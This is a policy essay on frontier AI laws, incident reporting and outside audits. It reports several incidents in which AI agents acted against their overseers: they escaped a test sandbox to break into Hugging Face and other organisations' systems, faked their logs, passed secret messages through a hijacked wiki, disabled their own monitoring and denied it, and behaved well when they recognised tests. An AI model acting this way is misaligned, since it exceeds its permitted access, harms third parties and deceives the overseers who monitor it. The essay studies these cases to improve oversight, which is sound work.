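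Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the bill made him "viscerally angry". He complained that it would tell the court to weigh the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public, without mentioning the harm of leaving it available. This somewhat overstates the imbalance, because the court could block a model only after finding a risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. But a judge would find the developer's evidence much easier to use, because the developer can document lost sales to the dollar while the government would be arguing about a disaster that hasn't happened.

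Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints. Stanciuc (2026) also reported the promised revision in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

The draft protects Anthropic's interests, but there are respectable reasons for some of it. In June the federal government had restricted the company's best models without a statute written for that purpose, so Anthropic's lawyers had good reason to want a judge involved. Hashim also considers the draft's provisions on security, models that escape containment and automated AI research better than the FRONTIER Act's. Letting evaluators certify themselves is much harder to defend, because a court's ability to protect a developer from arbitrary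 officials doesn't depend on whether the developer's auditors are competent.

A bill that no legislator has introduced shows what a company wants, and the outcry against it shows that others can resist. The history of California's laws gives more reason to worry about capture. In August 2024, after Anthropic and others raised concerns, legislators narrowed the attorney general's power under SB 1047 to sue before any harm had occurred. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that lobbying by technology companies also weakened SB 53. But Wiener also had to satisfy a governor who had vetoed SB 1047, so lobbying may not explain every cut.

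People also move between the two sides, as some contributors to the Carnegie report did. Tino Cuéllar, who helped lead the expert group Newsom convened after the veto, is now Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that he shaped the report to please a future employer, but the pool of advisers is so small that a state will have trouble finding ones with no past or future ties to the industry.

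### Whether size limits help the largest developers

A rule that applies to every company can strengthen the biggest ones even without lobbying. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied the outside suppliers that websites use for advertising and audience measurement. Soon after GDPR took effect, websites used about 15% fewer of these suppliers for European visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, so the market became about 17% more concentrated. The effect faded within months.

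Frontier AI laws mostly avoid this problem by exempting smaller companies. Illinois' law has the same $500 million revenue threshold as California's (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). A startup competing with OpenAI therefore avoids costs that OpenAI has to pay. Few growing companies would give up much growth to stay below the threshold and save a few million dollars in paperwork.

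The largest developers can still gain from such a law. They would benefit considerably from a single federal rule that overrides stricter state ones, and from a certificate they could show to worried customers. But legislators decide whether to offer these benefits in exchange for the duties. The Washington Examiner reported that industry groups opposed the first Obernolte-Trahan draft, which they probably would not have done if they all expected to profit from it.

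California's new recommendations could burden small companies again, because the Governor says "all AI companies must follow" the baseline standards. If the legislature takes "all" literally, a five-person startup will face the kind of fixed cost that hurt app developers. Giving small companies a short list of basic duties, and requiring outside testing only for the largest companies, would avoid most of the damage.

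### Set against the cost of waiting

Waiting also has a price, which is the harm that an earlier rule would have prevented. On a simple reckoning, it is worth having a rule a year earlier if

$$p \times r \times H > C$$

Here *p* is the chance of a serious incident during that year, *r* is the chance that the rule would prevent it, *H* is the harm the incident would do, and *C* is the cost of the rule, including delayed products.

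Suppose a disclosure law costs $100 million a year and would prevent one serious incident in ten, while pre-release approval costs $2 billion a year and would prevent half. If an incident does $10 billion of harm, disclosure pays for itself once the yearly chance of an incident passes 10%, and approval once it passes 40%. If the harm is $1 trillion, those thresholds drop to 0.1% and 0.4%. Someone who expects only moderate accidents can therefore sensibly accept disclosure and reject approval. The case for approval rests heavily on the possibility of a very large disaster. This calculation leaves out what legislators would learn during the year, which matters less if the harm is irreversible.

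*C* would be the easiest of the four numbers to find. Developers could report the staff time and money they spend on each duty. They could also record when each model was ready, when they released it and what caused any gap between the two. Without those records, a company can blame regulation for a delay caused by a shortage of chips.

Comparing states won't reveal the effect of frontier laws, because developers sell one model everywhere and no group is unaffected. The GDPR studies struggled for the same reason. Colorado's law would be easier to study, because employers and lenders make decisions about people in particular states. Once it applies, researchers could compare how rejection rates and the use of screening software changed in Colorado and in neighbouring states.

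To estimate *r*, investigators independent of both the developer and the regulator would review real incidents and judge which duties, if any, would have revealed each problem in time to stop it.

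## Whether disclosure laws catch what goes wrong

Between July 9 and 13, 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. California's SB 53, which had been in force for six months, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. But in August an official from that office told legislators that the break-in "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

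### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI was measuring how well two models could hack: GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, and a stronger model it had not released. It had loosened the models' usual restrictions for the test but tried to keep the agents off the internet. The agents got online anyway, guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and went there to get them. The California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for the August hearing, cites a count of 17,600 hacking actions over five days.

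According to KQED, Hugging Face detected and shut down the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16, and OpenAI identified the agents as its own on July 21. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), OpenAI says it knew nothing of the attack until Hugging Face disclosed it. If so, OpenAI could not have reported the attack any earlier. But OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity by its agents as early as May, so a duty to report warning signs might have alerted the state two months before the break-in.

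SB 53 contains no such duty. AGORA's copy of the statute lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require death, injury or catastrophic damage, but the break-in injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

In the fourth kind, a model uses "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around the company's controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

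In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) applied these conditions to the facts known in July. They thought the break-in arguably met the condition about evaluations, because OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking skill, not to provoke an attack on a real company. They were less sure it met the condition about deception, since nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions.

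In late August, the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an investigation that provided evidence on that point. According to Mission Local, they found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack. Faking a log is a very clear case of subverting a developer's monitoring.

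The condition about catastrophic risk is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena considered a break-in with little damage to be far from mass casualties. The opposite reading is also reasonable, because the statute lists cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models evading their developer's control among the routes to catastrophe, and these agents did both.

The state gave its view on August 10, about two weeks before the investigators published the evidence of faked logs. The timing illustrates the most serious flaw in the definition. A developer has to report only if it already knows that a model was deceptive and that catastrophic risk has risen, but reports are supposed to help officials find this out.

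The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that legislators did not intend SB 53 to make companies report "every cybersecurity incident." That is a fair reason to leave out stolen laptops and leaked passwords, but a weaker one for leaving out an attack on a third party by a company's own product.

### Other laws that might have applied

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident in the same words as California's law, according to Arnold and Llerena, so they should have the same gap, though companies benefit from having only one definition to learn.

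Europe's wording is broader. The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

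The main difficulty is that the act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, by the European think tank cep, places the evaluation in a regulatory gap because it was internal and one of the models was unreleased. But the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions (MLex, 2026), and it is unclear how it applies to a test that begins in isolation and ends on another company's servers. Since GPT-5.6 Sol was already public, OpenAI would have had trouble arguing that the act didn't apply at all. It would be harder to apply the act to an attack by an unreleased model alone, and developers usually run their strongest models internally before releasing them.

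Data-protection law may sometimes require disclosure where AI laws do not. HSF Kramer explains that British and European duties to report a personal data breach apply even if no human carried out the attack. But those duties fall mainly on the organisation that held the data. Hugging Face would have to report what it lost, while OpenAI, which knew far more about why the agents attacked, might not have to report anything.

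### Incidents that came out months later

Hugging Face revealed its break-in within days because the victim noticed. Other incidents took much longer to come out.

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to each other, in roughly 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered the activity. OpenAI confirmed the incident on September 5, weeks after its leadership learned of it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The company has since filed a report in Brussels, but the European Commission will not say when it was filed. The date matters because the European code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, allows five days for reporting a cybersecurity breach and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Nobody has shown that the wiki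 messages did measurable harm, so neither deadline clearly applies.

In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

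SB 53 would have done little for Australia. A breach with minor effects is reportable only if the agent also deceived OpenAI in a way that raised catastrophic risk. Even then, the report would have gone to California officials. The statute lets them share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but does not mention foreign governments. It also doesn't require a developer to tell the victim, which is a more serious omission for someone whose medical records are on the portal than a missing report to California.

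OpenAI has since disclosed far more than California's law appears to require. By October 16 it had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). Four days later it described two more recent cases, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing this, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026). This conduct seems closer to SB 53's deception category than the Hugging Face attack did, though the law's catastrophic-risk condition could still exclude it. The public can't tell whether OpenAI filed a report, because the state keeps these reports confidential.

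OpenAI deserves credit for publishing these cases, but it chose which ones to publish and when. Arnold and Llerena warn that under a voluntary system, companies that share information attract more scrutiny than those that keep quiet. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed cases of their own after the Hugging Face attack, and that none of these incidents triggered SB 53.

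Other parts of SB 53 may prove more useful than its incident rule. California's attorney general has announced an investigation into the Hugging Face attack, and the law lets him sue a company that breaks its own safety framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleges that OpenAI failed to publish risk assessments it had promised, including on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Outsiders can make such an allegation by comparing what a company promised to publish with what it published, but they can't check for an unfiled incident report that way. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

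### Capable models below the threshold

SB 53's reporting duty also applies only to models above the law's threshold of 10^26 training operations. In December 2026, Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year were trained with fewer operations than that, including some that advanced the frontier. He attributed this to rapid progress in algorithms, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

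Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. If so, a developer can match a model that took 10^26 operations a year later with only

$$\frac{10^{26}}{6} \approx 1.7 \times 10^{25}$$

After two years, a model of this ability needs about 2.8 × 10^24 operations. Even the EU's lower threshold of 10^25 would stop covering such models after roughly 15 months. If Northgate, the imaginary developer, trains each new model with 9 × 10^25 operations, just below California's threshold, its model a year from now would match one that would take 5.4 × 10^26 operations today. The law would not cover that model, even though it would be more capable than many models the law covers now.

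The statute counts fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes along with the original training, so Northgate can't avoid the threshold by splitting its work into stages. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post, relays a clarification on X that Anthropic's figure already includes these later stages. If so, counting them doesn't solve the law's problem. Commenters on the post could only guess which Claude models were above the threshold. The statute also doesn't specify whether to count the computation behind a large model when a developer uses its outputs to train a smaller one.

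A company remains a frontier developer if it has trained even one model above the threshold. Kaplan's "most" suggests that Anthropic has trained at least one, but many of the law's duties apply to each model separately.

| Duty under SB 53 | Model above 10^26 operations | Same large developer's model below it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Must cover the model | Need not cover it |
| Report on the model at release | Required | Not required |
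| Summaries of risk from internal use | Required | Not required |
| Reports of critical safety incidents | Required | "Encouraged, but not required" |
| Whistleblower protection | Applies to covered staff | Still applies to covered staff |

If an agent running on a model below the threshold shut down a hospital's computers and patients died, SB 53 would encourage but not require the developer to report it. Leading developers still publish safety documents for many such models, so little information is probably being lost for now, but they could stop publishing them without breaking this part of the law.

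An earlier version of SB 53 offered a quicker way to fix the problem by letting the attorney general adjust which developers it covers. Late amendments removed that power, along with the bill's coverage of models below the threshold, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Instead, the state's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and the legislature must pass a bill to adopt them. If the new rules took effect in January 2028, two years after SB 53 did, algorithms might have become 36 times as efficient in the meantime.

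A different technical measure might not work better. Jakub Pachocki's proposal for common limits relies partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before post-training. Kaplan objects that this loss misses much of what post-training adds. Radar Digital cites three versions of Claude Sonnet that had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Anthropic would instead combine tests of a finished model's capabilities, its ability to evade monitoring, and AI's share of the work of building new models.

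Those measures track the danger more closely, but developers can't know the results before they train a model. SB 53 directs the Department of Technology to favour definitions that companies can apply early and outsiders can verify. Counting operations meets both criteria, which is its main advantage. A simpler fix would be to use the count only to decide which companies the law covers. Once a company had trained one model above the threshold, its incident-reporting duties would apply to all its general-purpose models. That would add no companies, and the extra paperwork would be modest because few incidents meet the definition.

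### Employees who see a problem

When a company doesn't have to report a problem, an employee may be the only person who can. Critics say SB 53 protects too few employees. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for protection and weakened the safeguards critics wanted.

The new protections are substantial for the safety-risk staff they cover. A court can order temporary relief during a case and make the employer pay the legal fees of an employee who wins. The definitions in this part of the law are also broader. They cover all of the developer's general-purpose models, regardless of how much computation was used to train them, and they include theft of model weights that leads to either property damage or injury.

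The general whistleblower law that covers everyone else mainly protects people who report that their employer is breaking the law. It protects fewer people when the definition of an incident is narrow, because companies then have fewer reporting duties to break. If a network engineer at Northgate notices that an agent has been visiting a supplier's computers at night, and Northgate has no duty to report it, the engineer may not be able to point to a broken rule. A member of the safety team could still go to the attorney general, but only after finding a breach of SB 53 or a "specific and substantial danger" linked to a catastrophic risk. SB 53's definition of who is protected also mentions only employees, so a contractor hired to test Heron may get no protection from it.

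Extending protection to everyone who works on frontier models would place little burden on developers unless they planned to retaliate. SB 53 protects disclosures only to officials and to suitable people inside the company, and the employee must have reasonable cause for concern. These limits weaken the strongest argument for a narrower rule, which is that staff without safety training might misread what they see and disclose secrets for no good reason.

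### The defence, and proposed repairs

Supporters of SB 53 can reply that legislators meant it to expose gaps like these. A spokesperson for Governor Newsom told Mission Local that the law "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". Ziosi and colleagues defend the law as a way to generate evidence for later rules, and expect incidents to become more frequent and serious as AI improves.

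The defence is partly right. Because California had a definition, legislators could hold a hearing a month after the attack and ask officials why it didn't apply. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, said SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). But the public evidence of a gap came from Hugging Face, outside researchers and voluntary disclosures. If Hugging Face had missed the intrusion, disclosures under SB 53 might never have revealed that the law's definition was too narrow.

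Arnold and Llerena propose changes that go well beyond the 48-hour deadline and broader definition in California's autumn recommendations. Their changes would make the theft of a model or a loss of control reportable even if nobody is harmed. They would also require reports of events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in fields such as biology or hacking, or show that a safeguard failed. Deception would be enough to trigger a report but would no longer be necessary. An agency could revise the list of reportable incidents as it learned which ones mattered.

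Arnold and Llerena also want incident reports to include more. SB 53 requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. Officials trying to judge the Hugging Face attack would also need to know how secure the test environment was, what incentives OpenAI gave the agents, whether similar things had happened before, how long detection took, and how soon OpenAI warned the victim. Arnold and Llerena would give agencies the power to investigate so that they could get this information.

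Companies will reasonably worry about having to write long reports while trying to contain an incident. Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies send a brief notice first and a full account later, and group less urgent cases into periodic reports. They would also let companies submit some information in anonymous or combined form, so a developer isn't punished for searching its own records carefully.

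Information must also reach someone who can use it. SB 53 restricts summaries of the risks from companies' internal use of their models to state staff with a "specific need to know". Its provision for passing on incident reports doesn't mention these summaries. Arnold and Llerena propose sharing such information with the federal government, which has more expertise in national security. They note that the EU's AI Act already lets European authorities share information with other countries under confidentiality agreements. A similar arrangement in California could have helped Australia, provided the Medicare breach was also reportable.

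European lawmakers could narrow the testing exemption so that it covers work inside the laboratory but ends as soon as a model affects anyone outside. Researchers could still test dangerous abilities without reporting every experiment, but developers could no longer claim the exemption for a break-in that began as a test.

The legislators behind the laws in California, New York and Illinois have also asked for an industry-wide safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). OpenAI promised its own framework for disclosing incidents when it confirmed the wiki takeover. The pact or the framework could start sooner than a new law, but neither would help a regulator deal with the company most inclined to hide things.

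### What incident data could show

California's first public summary of incident reports will be hard to interpret. If it lists no incidents after a year in which OpenAI alone published more than 19 cases, the most likely reason will be the law's narrow definition of an incident. If it lists several, readers won't be able to match them to known events, because the law requires officials to combine the data and remove names. A rise in later years could mean that agents are behaving worse or that companies are reporting more.

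A count of incidents is much more informative when reported with the number of times something could have gone wrong. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own records, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker, and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Britain's AI Security Institute found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8%, as Mondaq (2026) reports. The two rates can't be compared directly, because the institute counted a wider range of misbehaviour and did so during tests of hacking ability. The institute published its account within a week of the last run, which shows how quickly an organisation can report when it is watching closely.

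Regulators should record four dates for each incident: when it began, when the developer discovered it, when the developer reported it and when the victim found out. SB 53's 15-day deadline starts at discovery, so a company that takes four months to notice a break-in and two weeks to report it still meets the deadline. A long gap before discovery would suggest poor monitoring, and one after it poor disclosure.

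Officials could also estimate how many incidents go unreported by comparing two lists. Suppose developers report 40 incidents in a year, outside researchers independently find 20, and 10 appear on both lists. Half of the researchers' cases were in the developers' reports, so the developers probably reported about half of all incidents. The estimated total is

$$N \approx \frac{40 \times 20}{10} = 80$$

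California already has a way to collect the second list. The Cal OES page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* links to a portal where developers and members of the public can confidentially report critical safety incidents. Hugging Face could have used it. However, the office must review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's. For the comparison to work, the portal would also have to accept a much wider range of incidents.

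The estimate of 80 would probably be too low. A victim's complaint often prompts the developer's own report, so the lists overlap more than they would by chance. Outsiders also can't see an agent that misbehaves entirely within its developer's network. To count those cases, someone independent of the developer would have to search a random sample of its internal logs.

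## Whether outside auditors can see enough and stay independent

Preparing material for an outside auditor can expose an incident before the auditor has looked at anything. In July 2026, Anthropic searched its records and found three break-ins by Claude models, but the search left out some transcripts it should have covered. Staff noticed the omission in August while collecting material for METR, and in the missing transcripts they found a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

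SB 53 requires no audit, so Anthropic could have kept those transcripts to itself. The FRONTIER Act would require audits, and the draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies. Either could make such discoveries routine, but only if the auditors see the right things and are independent enough to report what they find.

### What an audit covers

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out a detailed plan for these audits. Several of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that already test AI models, including METR, so they have a professional interest in the idea. Under the plan, auditors would check whether a company's safety claims are true and whether its systems and practices meet the relevant standards. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, security failures such as stolen weights, and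 harms from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence. SB 53 does not cover this last group.

They also want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. Suppose an imaginary company, Northgate, has a model called Heron, and an auditor tests the public version and finds it safe. Northgate's engineers may be using another version with fewer restrictions, and a week later the company may connect the public version to a new tool. A thief may also be able to copy Heron's weights from a badly guarded server and run them without restrictions. The auditor's finding was correct for the version tested, but it doesn't show that Northgate as a whole is safe.

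METR tried a company-wide approach in early 2026, when it assessed the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI (*Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, 2026). In a progress report that June, METR (2026) called periodic assessments of a company "much more promising" for misalignment risks than the usual check on one model at its public release. Periodic assessments are also the only kind that reliably covers models a company never releases.

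Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much readers can trust an audit. The costs are their own rough estimates.

| Level | Length and cost | What the auditor can use | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; its written reasoning; some internal documents; a few interviews | Anything the company hides; gaps between its documents and what staff do |
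| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some access to the model's inner workings; samples of training logs; records of computing use and decisions; interviews across the company | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; skilled fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models and training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; tampered chips |
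| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of the above, plus tamper-evident records, surprise inspections and several separate audit teams | New methods of evasion; unknown flaws in cryptography |

Audits at the two lower levels, AAL-1 and AAL-2, can catch mistakes and sloppiness but are unlikely to catch a company that lies. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible, though they thought heavy investment might make both possible during 2027.

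A shortage of expert auditors and limited access constrain outside audits more than money does. A $5 million annual audit would be 1% of revenue for the smallest company subject to SB 53's heavier duties. Without a law, auditors can see only what the company agrees to show them.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic shows how much the results depend on access. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. The argument is a chain of claims about what the models can do, how likely they are to have dangerous tendencies that nobody has noticed, and whether the company's safeguards would stop them. The report concedes that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

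*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's assessment in October. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk in July had been low. It based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. That reassurance is fragile because capabilities are improving quickly, and a later model may be able to do harm that these models couldn't.

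METR could not rule out misalignment, and it called Anthropic's report "far from adequate" for ruling it out confidently. It also doubted that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk. If METR is right about the methods, Anthropic's failure to find a serious problem is weak evidence that there wasn't one.

For this review, METR saw only the internal version of the report, and Jurkovic and colleagues describe their work as "relatively lightweight". They ran no tests of their own, so they had less evidence than even AAL-1 calls for. METR had more evidence in a 2025 pilot, which Brundage and colleagues count among the first AAL-1 audits. In that pilot, METR received an unredacted risk report, a draft critique by one of Anthropic's own teams, and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key employees.

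Anthropic could have vetoed the October review or redacted any part of it, but it did neither. The published risk report, however, left out some examples that led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Sixteen days later, METR published a much deeper investigation into how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic did not tell investors until November that it had met its threshold for AI-assisted research.

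METR saw far more evidence this time, but it could publish far less of the important evidence. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could say when redacted evidence had mattered to its findings, and it listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. It also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Other experts might therefore have interpreted it differently, but outsiders cannot check whether they would have.

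Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, thinks it is too early to talk of "verifying" companies' safety claims, because the claims are too vague to prove or disprove (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026). Cotra wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Rival companies could then copy methods that work, and other scientists could tell tough evaluators from friendly ones.

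Anthropic's reason for secrecy is respectable, since a detailed account of how to speed up AI research would help its competitors speed up theirs. But a company could use that reason to hide almost any embarrassing fact about its research. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors give unredacted reports to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. It would also help to let a second auditor read the evidence that was redacted and say publicly whether it supports the first auditor's conclusion.

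### How much testing can establish

An auditor with full access to a model still can't test it in every situation. If a model misbehaves in a proportion *p* of runs, the chance of seeing this at least once in *n* independent runs is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If Heron misbehaves in 0.8% of runs, an auditor who checks 100 runs has about a 55% chance of seeing it happen. Otherwise, the auditor will see 100 clean runs and may conclude that nothing is wrong. With 500 runs, the chance rises to 98%.

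Ruling out rarer problems takes far more testing. An auditor who sees no misbehaviour needs about 3/*p* runs to be 95% confident that the true rate is below *p*. For a rate of 1 in 10,000, that is about 30,000 clean runs, and a single bad run raises the total needed to about 47,000. If each run cost $20, the first 30,000 would cost $600,000, as much as the most expensive AAL-1 audit. Even at a rate of 1 in 10,000, Heron would misbehave 100 times a day if customers gave it a million tasks a day.

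Auditors can detect common misbehaviour with a small number of test runs. Britain's AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise 43 times, and in nine of those runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). If the runs were independent, the true rate under those conditions was probably between 11% and 35%. But the testers had turned on internet access and turned off the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally released models, so the figure is weak evidence of how often an ordinary customer would see such behaviour.

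This arithmetic assumes that the test runs resemble real use. Suppose Heron misbehaves in 1 of every 1,000 real tasks but recognises 99% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Of 30,000 test runs, only 300 would be informative, and there is a 74% chance that all 300 would be clean. If they were, the auditor would report with 95% confidence that Heron misbehaves less than once in 10,000 tasks, when the true rate is ten times higher. Running more tests of the same kind would barely help.

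The choice of tests also matters. All four of Anthropic's break-ins happened in exercises built by the same outside partner, which had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access when it was online. Thirty thousand runs of a correctly isolated exercise would not have revealed any of the break-ins.

Auditors can avoid some of these problems by reading logs of real work, where the model has less reason to suspect a test. People can't read 481 million transcripts, so Anthropic used an automated filter to pick out 9.2 million and had Claude review those. A model may overlook behavior that related models also fail to recognize as wrong, so an auditor should check a random sample by hand, including transcripts that the filter excluded. Looking inside the model for signs that it is hiding something could also help, which is one reason AAL-2 gives auditors access to some of the model's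 inner workings.

### Auditors who need the company's goodwill

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive promised outside evaluators such as METR ongoing, employee-like access, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers "No." METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has there.

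The last objection is the most serious. METR has criticized Anthropic despite its friendships. It reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 case that the risk from automated research was very low, and wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion" (METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*). But Anthropic could decline to invite METR back after a bad report, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. Because METR raises money from donors, it depends on Anthropic more for access than for fees.

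The best evidence on how such dependence affects auditors comes from Indian factories. Gujarat required certain polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year trial with the state's pollution regulator at 473 plants, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly assigned 233 plants to a new system and left the rest under the old one.

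Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent teams went back to some plants to repeat the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings proved accurate.

The old system was largely corrupt. Its auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many reported readings were clustered suspiciously just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants they audited also cut pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation, which is modest compared with the usual differences between plants.

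The state already licensed these auditors and limited how long each could work for the same plant, but neither rule kept them honest while the plant chose and paid its own auditor. The trial changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each change contributed.

The lesson about incentives should apply to AI, since an auditor who wants repeat business has the same reason to please Northgate as to please a dye factory. A central fund would also be easy to copy by charging every frontier developer a levy. Random assignment would be harder to copy because few organisations can do this work and rival developers may object to sharing an auditor.

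Return visits let a second team measure the same chimney and compare numbers. This method only partly carries over to AI, because nobody has an instrument that measures misalignment. But a second team could still check much of what an AI auditor reports. It could rerun a sample of tests, or check whether Northgate really delayed a release when its framework required it. Regulators could start by paying auditors for accuracy on those questions.

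Gujarat's regulator could also order a polluting plant to close, so an honest reading put the plant at real risk. If a state had no power to act on a report about Northgate, an honest one would matter much less.

### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 makes audits compulsory but leaves most of the details vague. Since July 2023, an employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates has had to get a yearly bias audit from an independent auditor, publish a summary and tell applicants about the tool. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio is 0.8. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a very low ratio and keep using the tool, unless doing so breaks another law.

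For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for audit reports and notices to applicants at 391 employers. They found 18 reports and 13 notices. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is exempt or ignoring the law.

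In *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 people who worked with the law. They found that lobbying had narrowed the definition of a covered tool until most companies considered theirs exempt, that auditors struggled to get data from employers and software vendors, and that people disagreed about who counted as an independent auditor. Enforcement was also weak. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's own staff found 17 potential violations at the same companies.

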